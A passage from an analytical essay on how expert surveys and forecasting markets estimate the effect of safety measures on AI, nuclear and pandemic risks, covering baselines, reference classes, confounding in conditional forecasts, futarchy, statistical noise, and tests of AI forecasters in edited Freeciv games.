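| 99% | 1% |

If respondents count the measures they expect as part of the world "without mitigation", a measure looks less useful the more certain they are that it will happen. Experts might credit a safeguard that halves the risk with only a 1% reduction because it is almost inevitable. A government that cancelled the safeguard because of that estimate would double the risk.

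The small figure is still the right answer to some questions. In the example with a 90% chance of adoption, a campaign that made adoption certain would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, because the measure would probably have happened anyway. Someone deciding whether to repeal the measure needs the full 10-point figure.

The nuclear survey used an unconditional baseline, but this probably made little difference because respondents thought the policies were unlikely to be adopted. Solving the formula for *r* with a 15% chance of adoption raises the median expert's estimated reduction for the crisis communications network from 25% to about 28%. For the joint framework on AI in nuclear command systems, a 20% chance of adoption raises it from 20% to 24%. These corrections are rough because they combine medians, and because Williams and colleagues allowed three more years for adoption when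 they asked about its likelihood than when they asked about the policies' effects.

A baseline can also include an existing version of the measure being estimated. The crisis network, for example, would build on hotlines that some states already have. Respondents who expected little from failsafe reviews noted that nuclear-armed states regularly conduct their own. They may have thought that another review would add little, even if past reviews had greatly reduced the risk.

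The baseline also complicates comparisons between surveys and forecasting platforms. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms, within an order of magnitude. But platform forecasts are usually unconditional, so they allow for new safety measures that the business-as-usual scenario excludes. If new measures were 90% likely and would halve a risk, the business-as-usual estimate would be about 1.8 times the unconditional one, even if the two groups agreed completely about AI.

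### The past cases that respondents start from

Respondents also need a starting rate for the baseline, and many take it from a reference class of past cases. In the AI experts' comments, one expected developers to release products that they know are harmful, as car and chemical companies have done. Another took nuclear safety as the model, reasoning that nobody there cuts costs on security. A third compared large numbers of AI agents to a virus or an invasive species that people release and can't take back. An expert on misalignment instead extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and expected that by 2030 models would handle tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours.

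In the nuclear survey, people who gave low forecasts pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which they credited to deterrence. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of several global catastrophes. Participants also drew on past pandemics and, for AI, on cases in which more capable agents displaced weaker ones.

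These records often can't settle the disagreement. The median nuclear expert's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045 is about 0.24% a year, and the median superforecaster's 1% is about 0.05%. If the higher rate had applied since 1945, the world would have had an 82% chance of reaching 2024 without such a catastrophe, compared with 96% at the lower rate. The absence of a catastrophe is unsurprising at either rate, so anyone who infers a very low risk from the record must also be relying on an explanation of it, such as deterrence.

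Near misses are more common, but people disagree about what counts as one. Williams and colleagues gave participants six lists of nuclear close calls. The longer lists average one close call every two or three years, while the strictest has three since 1945, or one every 24 years.

The starting date of a historical count can matter just as much. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that a conflict between North and South Korea would kill more than 500 people in a calendar year before 2030. The background material listed three such years since 1945 and 76 without one, which implies a chance of about 20% over the six years to 2030. All three were during the Korean War, so a count that starts after the 1953 armistice would include none. The median expert estimate was 8%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 3.3%.

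Some forecasters may project one yearly rate into the future. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Williams and colleagues calculate that all three forecasts imply a yearly risk of 0.11% or 0.12%. In an all-things-considered forecast, the yearly risk could fall as states adopt safeguards or rise as weapons spread. Perhaps the specialists thought these changes would cancel out, or perhaps they chose a yearly rate and multiplied it by the number of years.

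Historical rates also reflect the safety work of their time. The background material lists at least 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons from the 1950s to the 2000s, and no known accidental nuclear explosion. The weapons had safety devices and the crews had handling rules, so the record doesn't show how often weapons would explode without those precautions.

Forecasters can count the same safety work twice if they forget that the historical record already reflects the effect of safety work. Suppose the record of an older technology suggests a 2% risk of disaster, and regulators prevented three-quarters of the disasters that would otherwise have happened. Without them, the risk would have been 8%. A forecaster who takes 2% as the risk from unregulated AI, then removes three-quarters of it for regulation, gets 0.5%. The forecaster will report that regulation removes 1.5 percentage points,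 when the older technology's record suggests 6.

Past rates also reflect how societies reacted to warnings. An expert on competition between AI developers argued that companies will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" (the American reactor accident of 1979) because the public and regulators would turn against them. An unconditional forecast allows for such reactions, but the business-as-usual scenario, read literally, excludes them for five years, even if an AI accident kills thousands of people in the first year. It's hard to think of a historical case in which governments and companies changed nothing after a disaster like that, so past rates are a poor guide to this scenario.

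Philosophers have no agreed method for choosing the right reference class. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs among 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each group has a different death rate. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but two narrow classes can give different probabilities, and the narrowest class for advanced AI contains no past cases. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects both theories that define probability as a frequency and theories that treat it as a degree of belief, if the latter are to specify which beliefs should guide decisions. He proposed that every probability is relative to some description of the case, but conceded that this doesn't settle which description to act on. Two experts can therefore have the same data, make no arithmetic mistakes and still start from different baselines.

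### What a fall in all 24 risks can show

The average severity of all 24 AI risks fell when the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues used a test that compares each expert's two answers, and all 24 decreases were statistically significant, with effect sizes from 0.73 to 0.84. On the usual formula for this test, the effect size reaches its maximum of about 0.87 when every respondent moves in the same direction, so nearly everyone who changed their answer must have lowered it. But the effect size depends on the direction and rank of the changes, not their absolute size. It would have reached the maximum even if every expert had lowered every severity score by only a hundredth of a point.

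The question encouraged experts to report a fall in risk by describing the efforts as cost-effective, which implies that they reduce at least some risks. They could be cost-effective overall and still do nothing about a particular risk, such as toxic content. But when a survey asks about toxic content with mitigations in place, it's natural to assume that some of them address it.

The nuclear survey suggests that this matters most when a question covers many measures at once. Depending on the policy, 11% to 42% of the experts expected a single policy to have no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Only 4% expected no effect from all six together, and 93% expected the risk to fall. Evidently, even experts who thought a specific policy was useless usually expected at least one of the others to work. The AI experts judged only an unspecified set of measures, so we would expect their estimates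 to fall for all 24 risks even if they thought many of the possible measures were worthless.

Asking the same experts about both scenarios makes the estimated differences more precise, but it may also enlarge them. An expert who puts a risk at 20% and then reads that governments are making cost-effective efforts against it can see that the researchers are looking for a change, and repeating 20% would imply that the efforts are useless. The later rounds may have preserved any gap that arose this way, because the survey automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers.

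One participant noticed that their own estimates for overreliance shifted by about 5 percentage points between the scenarios, and asked how much cognitive bias there was in choosing a round number like 5 or 10. The survey's data are public, so researchers could check whether individual experts subtracted a similar number of points from every risk or more from the larger ones.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the largest risks fell furthest. Larger risks have more *headroom*, or room to fall. Experts may also think those risks are easier to reduce, or mitigations may already be under way. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between the three.

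A simple calculation suggests that headroom could explain much of the pattern. If the experts had cut every risk by 44%, the reduction for dangerous capabilities, the absolute reductions for five of the seven risks in the earlier table would be within 1 percentage point of the actual ones. The exceptions are competitive dynamics, which fell by 2.3 points more than predicted, and environmental harm, which fell by 2.5 points less. Any information the survey contains about which risks are easiest to reduce is most likely to be in these two exceptions, though sampling error could account for differences of that size.

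Some real benefits may not show up in estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An expert on false information doubted that any amount of spending could keep its cost below $100 billion over five years, the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. A measure that cut the cost from $300 billion to $150 billion would not change this expert's estimate.

### Survey designs that would separate the explanations

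Researchers could test what respondents mean by business as usual by randomly assigning groups of them different baselines. For example, one group would estimate the risk with no safety work, and another with today's safeguards frozen on a stated date. Another group would get the original wording. If its answers resembled those of the group with frozen safeguards, that would suggest most people read the original wording that way.

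Random assignment could also show how much the estimated reduction depends on asking the same person about both scenarios. Half the respondents would see only the business-as-usual scenario, and the other half only the scenario with mitigations. This would require far more experts than the AI survey had. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 participants reported the relevant expertise, and the published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Had they been split into two groups, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, larger than the 9-point fall in the survey. Reducing the margin to 4.5 points would need about 320 experts in each group.

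A cheaper option is to ask everyone about both scenarios in random order. The first answers alone would give a comparison between separate groups, though an imprecise one, and researchers could check whether the gap grows once people have seen both questions. They could also describe a world with the safeguards already in place and ask how much the risk would rise if people abandoned them. If experts really think mitigations lower a risk from 21.5% to 12%, those who start at 12% should raise it to about 21.5%. A much smaller rise would suggest that people adjust too little from their starting number.

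The survey could ask respondents to list the measures they have in mind, and how likely each is to happen anyway, before they give a number. The nuclear survey came close to this by naming the policies and asking separately about adoption. With both answers, researchers could compare experts who imagined similar measures and correct for those the baseline already includes.

Researchers would need a different kind of question to account for headroom. They could tell respondents to assume that each of several risks is 10%, list the safeguards already in use, and ask how much a specific new measure would lower each risk. Every risk would then have the same room to fall, so a larger reduction would mean that respondents expect the measure to work better against that risk.

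## Why two conditional forecasts may not reveal an effect

Even if every respondent imagines the same baseline and the same measure, the difference between their two answers may not be the measure's effect. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with face masks. Suppose forecasters in 2020 had estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government mandated masks, and how many if it didn't. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an outbreak is bad, so a forecaster might take a mandate as a sign of a worse outbreak and predict more deaths with one than without, even if she was convinced that mandates save lives.

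Her answers are *conditional forecasts*, written P(Y|X), which give the probability of an outcome Y given that we observe X. A *causal forecast*, written P(Y|do(X)), gives the probability of Y if someone brings X about. Seeing a barometer fall makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down does not. People deciding whether to adopt a safety measure need causal forecasts, because they want to know what their decision would change.

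### How a useful programme can look harmful

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a safety programme, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the danger is severe and 2% if it is mild. The programme would halve either figure. Governments know more about the danger than forecasters do, and they adopt the programme 80% of the time if the danger is severe and 20% of the time if it is mild.

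The causal forecasts are simple averages, because we learn nothing about how severe the danger is from a programme that someone imposes regardless of it. The risk is (20% + 2%)/2 = 11% without the programme and (10% + 1%)/2 = 5.5% with it.

The conditional forecasts take another step. Governments adopt the programme against a severe danger in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases and against a mild one in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. A forecaster who learns that they adopted it should therefore think there is an 80% chance that the danger is severe. If she learns that they didn't, she should put that chance at 20%. Her forecasts are then

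with the programme: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

without it: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The programme actually removes 5.5 percentage points of risk, but the difference between the two forecasts makes it seem to add 2.6. It is a mistake to read that difference as the programme's effect, even though both forecasts are correct. If the same situation came up thousands of times, catastrophe would follow 8.2% of adoptions and 5.6% of refusals, so the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated.

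The severity of the danger is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the decision and the outcome. A confounder can also make a measure look better than it is. The programme halves the risk in every row of this table, and only the governments' habits differ between rows.

| Adoption if severe | Adoption if mild | Forecast given adoption | Forecast given no adoption | Apparent effect on risk |
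|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 46% higher |
| 70% | 30% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1% lower |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 30% lower |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 50% lower |
| 20% | 80% | 2.8% | 16.4% | 83% lower |

Hostility between states could produce the seemingly perverse result in the last row, by making a danger worse and also preventing the states from agreeing on precautions.

Forecasters could remove the distortion by estimating the risk with and without the programme for a severe danger, then doing the same for a mild one. Averaging the severe and mild estimates with 50:50 weights gives the correct risks of 5.5% with the programme and 11% without it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, published by the blogger Anders_H in 2015, suggests controlling for confounders in this way. Its example is a set of bets on whether the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un would press the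 nuclear button under different US presidents, with his possible overthrow as the confounder. The method works if his overthrow is the only confounder. If ten yes-or-no factors mattered, forecasters would have to consider 1,024 combinations, and they could still have missed another factor.

### The dispute over decision markets

People have argued about this problem most thoroughly in connection with betting. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces decision markets to an article he wrote in 1999. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to fire the chief executive. It could open one market on the future share price if it fires her and another on the price if it keeps her. The board can then compare the two prices and choose the option with the higher one. Once it decides, the market for the rejected option cancels all bets and returns the money. In the political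 version, which Hanson called futarchy, voters would decide what they want, and markets would estimate which policies are most likely to achieve it.

The two prices are a pair of conditional forecasts backed by money. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that such markets share all the problems of observational studies. A low share price in the market for firing the executive might mean that traders think she is good at her job, or that boards tend to fire people when a company is already failing. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* puts the objection in terms of decision theory, arguing that the markets favour policies that correlate with welfare, whether or not they cause it.

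Dynomight later made the argument with a thought experiment about two coins, which Hanson quotes at length. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on both coins. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when the markets close, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. A day before the close, the organiser reveals which side coin B always lands on.

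Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, yet a contract on coin B is worth more. If coin B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the market chooses coin A and the bettor gets her money back. If it is the heads coin, she wins. She therefore loses only if the market makes a mistake after the revelation. Hanson allows for that by supposing that the market picks the wrong coin with some probability α, whichever way coin B turns out. The fair price of a coin B contract before the revelation, in dollars, is then

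0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

This is $1 if the market never errs and 96 cents if it errs 5% of the time. It falls to the true 59 cents only at α = 50%, when the choice of coin is unrelated to what people have learned.

Bolton Bailey ran the experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the site's newsletter, the price of coin B rose quickly to 90%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 14% in the formula. Another user tried to correct the gap by creating derivative markets on both coins, but the gap persisted.

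By the time these markets closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right, so a decision-maker who waited until then would have chosen well. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which nobody knows when the markets will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what coin B is. On any other number, nothing happens.

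The market is equally likely to close before or after the revelation. If it closes before and coin B has the higher price, coin B gets flipped whether or not it is the heads coin. If it closes after, coin B gets flipped only if it is the heads coin. So coin B gets flipped in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5% of all cases and lands heads in 59% of all cases, which makes its contract worth 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents. That is more than coin A's 60 cents, so if the market closes before the revelation, the worse coin gets flipped. With these numbers, this lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger, because coin B would have the higher price as long as its chance of being the heads coin was above 43%.

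Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has known about it since 1999. It arises when someone makes a decision using information that arrived after traders set the price. He advises decision-makers to announce the timing of a decision shortly before they make it, and to let people with inside information trade, so that the price already reflects what the decision-makers know. If the right time to decide is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

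This is a good answer for the coins. A decision can act as evidence only if it reveals something the forecaster didn't know. In the safety programme example, a forecaster who already knew that the danger was severe would put the risk at 10% with the programme and 20% without it, and the difference would be the true effect. But the answer is hard for governments to apply, because officials with secret intelligence about another state's weapons aren't going to trade on it in a public market.

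*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* defends futarchy differently, by arguing that the coin market is as contrived as a gerrymandered election. Its reasons are that real traders never know the exact odds, the truth about one option doesn't usually come out just before the decision, and a real government could consult several markets instead of obeying one. The second reason seems wrong for safety policy, because governments commission tests and reviews to learn about a measure before committing to it. An expert who forecasts the risk "if governments adopt" an unproven safeguard may reasonably assume that they would adopt it only after it had passed its trials. Her forecast would then make the safeguard look better than today's evidence supports.

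The newsletter describes a second experiment, in which Manifold users played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, they bet on whether each of the three moves would lead to them winning the series, then played the move with the highest price. Tumbles locked in his move before the betting opened and could also bet until 12 hours before the round ended. The Manifold users won 4–3. That is little evidence for futarchy, since a player who moves at random has an even chance of winning a best-of-seven series. It also doesn't address the objection, because the right move can have the highest price even if the market misprices the alternatives.

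### Asking about immediate implementation

Karger and colleagues try to avoid confounding by changing the question. Forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome as things stand, then estimate it again assuming that the government implements a policy immediately, with everything else equal in the short run. For example, they might estimate the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023, first as things stand and then assuming that the United States immediately doubles its funding for the World Health Organization. The researchers used this approach when they asked superforecasters to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and they scored the forecasters on how well they predicted one another's answers.

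In the safety programme example, a forecaster who imagines the programme starting today has no reason to think the danger is worse than she thought yesterday, so she gives 5.5%, the correct causal forecast.

A policy's effect is harder to forecast if the policy doesn't start immediately. Karger and colleagues point out that if forecasters in March 2020 had considered a mask mandate that began in March 2021, they would first have had to imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then. The same would apply to an AI safety law that starts in 2029, because its effect would depend on what AI systems could do at that point.

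Their first question still uses an unconditional baseline, which already includes some chance of the policy. In our example, governments adopt the programme half the time, so the unconditional forecast is the average of 8.2% and 5.6%, or 6.9%. The reduction would appear to be 6.9% − 5.5% = 1.4 points, or 20%. For a measure that halves the risk and has a 50% chance of happening anyway, the formula in the previous section gives 33%, but it assumes that adoption is unrelated to the danger. Here governments tend to adopt the programme where the danger is greatest, so the baseline already includes more of its benefit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the issue in a footnote and suggest a third question, about the outcome if the government does not implement the policy immediately. For a risk that stretches over several years, that question would also have to rule out adopting the policy later.

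"All else equal" can be hard to imagine. Suppose hostile nuclear-armed states begin to obey a new arms treaty tomorrow. It isn't clear why they would obey unless their relations had also improved, and then all else isn't equal. A respondent has to either imagine an implausible world or give a forecast that mixes the treaty's effect with that of better relations. The problem is worst for large international agreements, whose success depends on the goodwill that produced them. It is much milder for something like a software filter, which a company could switch on today.

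Researchers also can't be sure that respondents follow the instruction. To test this, they could give half the respondents the immediate wording and ask the other half what they would forecast if they learned years later that governments had adopted the measure. If both groups gave the same answers about a measure that governments are likely to adopt only in an emergency, the respondents given the immediate wording probably aren't following the instruction.

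### Making some decisions at random

Random decisions remove confounding, which is why medical researchers use them. Hanson notes that they would also do this in decision markets. A government could promise to decide by lottery on 5% of occasions and settle bets only on those. The lottery's result would depend only on chance, so traders could learn nothing from it about the danger, and the price for each option would be a causal forecast.

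The lottery itself might add little risk. With two options, it would choose the worse one 2.5% of the time. If that means going without the programme in our example, which adds 5.5 points of risk, the lottery adds about 0.14 points per decision on average. The bigger difficulty is getting anyone to bet. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* observes that a trader who could earn 4% in a savings account may not bother to correct a badly wrong price if half of such bets are cancelled. Under this lottery, each option's market would cancel its bets 97.5% of the time.

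Nobody is going to randomise the largest decisions, such as whether to ratify an arms treaty, and if a government did, there would be only one outcome to observe. Randomising is more realistic for small, frequent decisions, such as which of several similar grant applications to fund or which laboratories to inspect first.

A survey could still ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether governments would adopt the measure, and to estimate the risk for each outcome. Like the immediate wording, this gives respondents a reason for adoption that is unrelated to the danger. It also supplies a better baseline, because the reason for non-adoption is unrelated to the danger too. But a treaty between enemies would still be just as hard to imagine.

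### What the safety surveys asked

None of the three surveys of AI, biological and nuclear risk used random decisions, and some guarded against confounding better than others.

The AI survey had the least protection against confounding. Saeri and colleagues told experts to assume that organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts, but not why they make them, when they start or what else stays the same. An expert could imagine either today's world with the efforts added or a world whose conditions had led to them. Competition between developers is probably weaker in the second world, because racing discourages precautions. Racing also increases the danger, so it is a confounder that exaggerates the benefit, as in the last row of the table. This may have inflated the large fall for competitive dynamics. An expert who thought that governments would act only after a frightening accident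 would have underestimated the benefit instead.

Respondents to the biosecurity survey estimated how the risk of an epidemic would change "conditional on" different AI capabilities and safeguards, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it. That wording invites conditional forecasts. However, the safeguards' effect came from comparing two estimates that held AI's abilities constant, since respondents assumed in both cases that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The most obvious confounder, how dangerous the AI systems turn out to be, therefore couldn't differ much between the two answers. Other confounders could differ. For example, if major economies have made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA by 2028, that may be because someone has already attempted an attack.

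The strongest safeguard was the nuclear survey's instruction to count only what each policy would cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the 50% reduction applies if governments fully implement all six policies, so it does not cover treaties that states sign and then neglect.

Some conditional forecasts are useful because they treat the condition as evidence of risk rather than a cause of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of a laboratory trial, forecasters said that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times better at the work. That result wouldn't cause any outbreaks, but governments could use the forecast to judge how worried to be if they saw it.

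### Noise in the difference

Good wording doesn't make the difference precise. If A is a respondent's forecast without the measure and B is the forecast with it, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two answers, which measure how far each answer typically falls from its average. The correlation ρ is 1 if the answers rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If both standard deviations are 4 percentage points, the variance of the difference is 32(1 − ρ). The last column shows how many independent respondents a survey would need to estimate the average difference to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence.

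| Correlation between the answers | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 13 |

The difference between two forecasts is less noisy than a single forecast only if the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the difference is as noisy as a single forecast, but the effect being estimated is smaller than the risk itself. An error of 4 percentage points matters more when estimating a 2-point reduction than when estimating a 20% risk.

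In the AI survey, the business-as-usual average for weapons and cyberattacks has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the average with mitigations is equally uncertain, the 9-point fall has a margin of error of about 6 points if the correlation between the two forecasts is 0.5, and about 3 points if it is 0.9. The fall is distinguishable from zero in both cases. But the 7-point fall for power centralisation differs from it by only 2 points, which is less than either margin, so the survey gives little reason to think that mitigations would do more against weapons and cyberattacks than against power centralisation. Researchers could calculate the actual correlation from the survey's public data.

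Pairing the forecasts helps because some errors affect both. The absolute reduction is unaffected if both forecasts are off by the same number of percentage points, and the relative reduction is unaffected if both are off by the same proportion. Pessimists probably make both kinds of error, so neither measure cancels all of their error.

Errors that affect only one answer don't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If experts agree about business as usual but picture different mitigations, only their second answers will differ, which lowers the correlation between the two answers. Rounding each answer to the nearest 5% can also add an error of up to 2.5 points to each, and so up to 5 points to the difference.

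Errors that respondents share are harder to remove, because a larger sample doesn't average them out. Experts read the same papers, and in a Delphi study they also read one another's comments. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 100 respondents is only about as precise as the average of 9 independent ones.

A high correlation between paired answers isn't a sign of accuracy either. If every expert took 5 points off their first answer, the correlation would be 1 and the difference would have no noise, but it would contain no information about the measure. Confounding can also produce consistent answers. In the example of the safety programme, a thousand well-informed forecasters could all answer 8.2% and 5.6%, and the difference would be precise but would wrongly suggest that the programme was dangerous.

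## How conditional and counterfactual forecasts have scored

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, offers conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely an event is if another event happens and how likely it is if that other event doesn't. Metaculus' *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs* gives the example of whether the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if the rival search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024, had about 60 conditional pairs.

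Metaculus does not appear to have published calibration figures for the tournament or for conditional pairs in general. Even good figures would be weak evidence that the gap between the two forecasts in a pair is accurate, because only one of them can be scored.

Scoring many pairs is of limited help, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in both branches and still miss the condition's effect in every pair. For example, she might answer 30% to both halves of every pair, when the true chance in half of the pairs is 40% if the condition holds and 20% if it doesn't, and in the rest it is the other way round. The events will then happen 30% of the time whether or not their conditions held, even though the condition makes a 20-point difference in every pair.

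A rival who knew the true chances would beat her average Brier score by only 0.01. Over 60 pairs, the rival would score better about 80% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 220 pairs. If the true chances were 35% and 25%, a gap about as large as the biggest reductions in the AI survey, reaching 95% would take about 900 pairs. Even then, the rival would have shown skill at conditional forecasting, which is not necessarily skill at judging what a policy causes.

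### Two forecasts for the 2020 election

One set of conditional forecasts does have published scores. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect forecasts of five American indicators, once assuming Donald Trump won that year's election and once assuming he didn't. An Open Philanthropy employee scored them against 2022 data in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*. On the logarithmic score in this table, a forecaster who treated every permitted value as equally likely would get zero. Each extra point means the forecasters gave the true value twice as much probability.

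| Indicator | Log score | Gap between the two forecasts, as a share of the permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | minus infinity | 8.8% |
| S&P 500 share index | 2.9 | 7.5% |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | −1.1 | 1.6% |
| Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | −2.4 | 0.8% |
| GDP | 1.4 | 0.3% |

Only the forecasts for share prices and GDP beat chance. The forecasters expected 100,000 to 300,000 COVID-19 deaths and gave no probability to the actual figure of about 750,000. They expected the United States to rank about 19.9th for happiness if Trump won and 18.4th if he lost. He lost and it ranked 15th, so they missed by 3.4 places, more than twice the gap between their two forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap.

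The post's author suggests that if a method's usual error is larger than the gap between two conditional forecasts, the gap is more likely to be noise. That may be too harsh, because errors shared by both forecasts need not affect the gap. New variants drove the waves that the forecasters missed, and would presumably have arrived under either president. Someone who foresaw them would have raised both forecasts, perhaps without changing the gap, but nobody can check this because Trump lost.

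The author also wondered how useful conditional forecasts are if they barely differ between presidents, but conceded that presidents may have little effect on most of these indicators. Some conditions do change forecasts a lot. When the post appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a 37% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if AI reached roughly human level by 2040, and a 22% chance if it didn't. Metaculus may have to wait until 2050 to score either forecast.

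### Games that researchers can run twice

In a computer game, researchers can observe a counterfactual outcome by saving the game, changing one thing and letting both versions continue. They can't do this in the real world. For example, *FutureSim* (2026) replays real news to AI forecasters but tests only their predictions, because testing the effects of actions would require accurately simulating worlds that never existed.

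US intelligence analysts review past failures by asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, from the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, points out that hardly anyone had measured whether such judgments are accurate, so there was little evidence that the reviews usually drew the right lessons. The FOCUS programme used games to study this kind of reasoning. It aimed to develop better methods and test them by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

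In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, who took part in the programme, says IARPA chose the strategy game Civilization 5 because, like real history, it is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a part. Teams had to judge, for instance, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. They had to be careful about applying real-world knowledge, since the game has its own logic. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" that people who become good at reasoning about simulated worlds will also do better in the actual one.

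IARPA says FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures, and the programme's results don't appear to be public. So we can't tell how accurate the participants were or which methods helped.

### AI forecasters in edited games

Published scores do exist for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. They stopped 11 games at turn 60 and gave the models a written report on each, including every civilisation's cities, technologies and treasury. The models then forecast the state of each game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270.

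To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, made one change and played on. One change switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. That was a large sum, since the richest civilisation in their sample game had 455 gold at turn 60.

Nine models made forecasts for the original game, then again after learning of the change. Lee and colleagues measured how much closer the second forecast came to what happened in the edited game. Every model's forecasts improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are probably in Brier points. If so, they are modest, since the same models' average Brier scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions about the games ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

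A gain also doesn't show that a model judged the size of the effect well. Suppose a model's first forecast was exactly right, the intervention really raises the chance of an event by Δ, and the model raises its forecast by d. The expected Brier penalty for error falls from Δ² to (d − Δ)², so the gain is

Δ² − (d − Δ)² = d(2Δ − d)

This is positive for any shift in the right direction that is less than twice the true effect. If the first forecast was wrong, the model can gain while getting the direction wrong. For example, if the intervention raises the chance of an event from 30% to 40% and the model's forecast moves from 50% to 45%, the second forecast is closer to the truth, but the shift implies that the intervention made the event less likely.

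A stricter test would compare the forecast difference with the actual difference. Lee and colleagues suggest rerunning each simulated world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the resulting frequencies. The AI survey's figures for dangerous capabilities were 21.5% and 12%. With 1,000 runs of each version, researchers could measure a fall between those levels to within about 3 percentage points.

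Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" alone would change a model's answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a conditional question whose condition changed nothing, and its Brier score was 0.165, close to its baseline of 0.169. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They conclude that the model was responding to the intervention and not just to the wording. That seems right, but the model's forecasts were inaccurate. They don't explain how such a bad score fits with the positive gains for the republic. Perhaps the edited games were so much harder to predict that the original forecasts would have done even worse.

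Even without interventions, the models' forecasts were less accurate further into the future, with the average Brier score rising from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. The models also underestimated how likely bad outcomes were. On the last two forecast dates, treasuries fell below the models' 10th percentile in about half of cases, when they should have done so in only 10%. A forecaster with the same fault would greatly underestimate risk.

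The study provides almost no evidence about human forecasters. Ten members of the public each answered 24 questions about two games, with no interventions. Individuals averaged 0.171 on an error measure that extends the Brier score to quantities, and the group's combined forecast scored 0.154. Assigning equal probability to all five answer ranges would have scored 0.152, slightly better than both.

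Lee and colleagues call the intervention tests demonstrations. They warn that skill at Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents, because the game's computer players follow fixed rules. Models that scored higher on the game's ordinary questions also tended to score higher on real-world forecasting questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models.

The models Lee and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now out of date, and AI forecasters have improved quickly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. AI could therefore soon produce skilled forecasts for thousands of possible safety measures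 at little cost. But those questions were only about what would actually happen. Newer models would need to take a test like Lee and colleagues' to show whether they can also judge how much difference a measure makes.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

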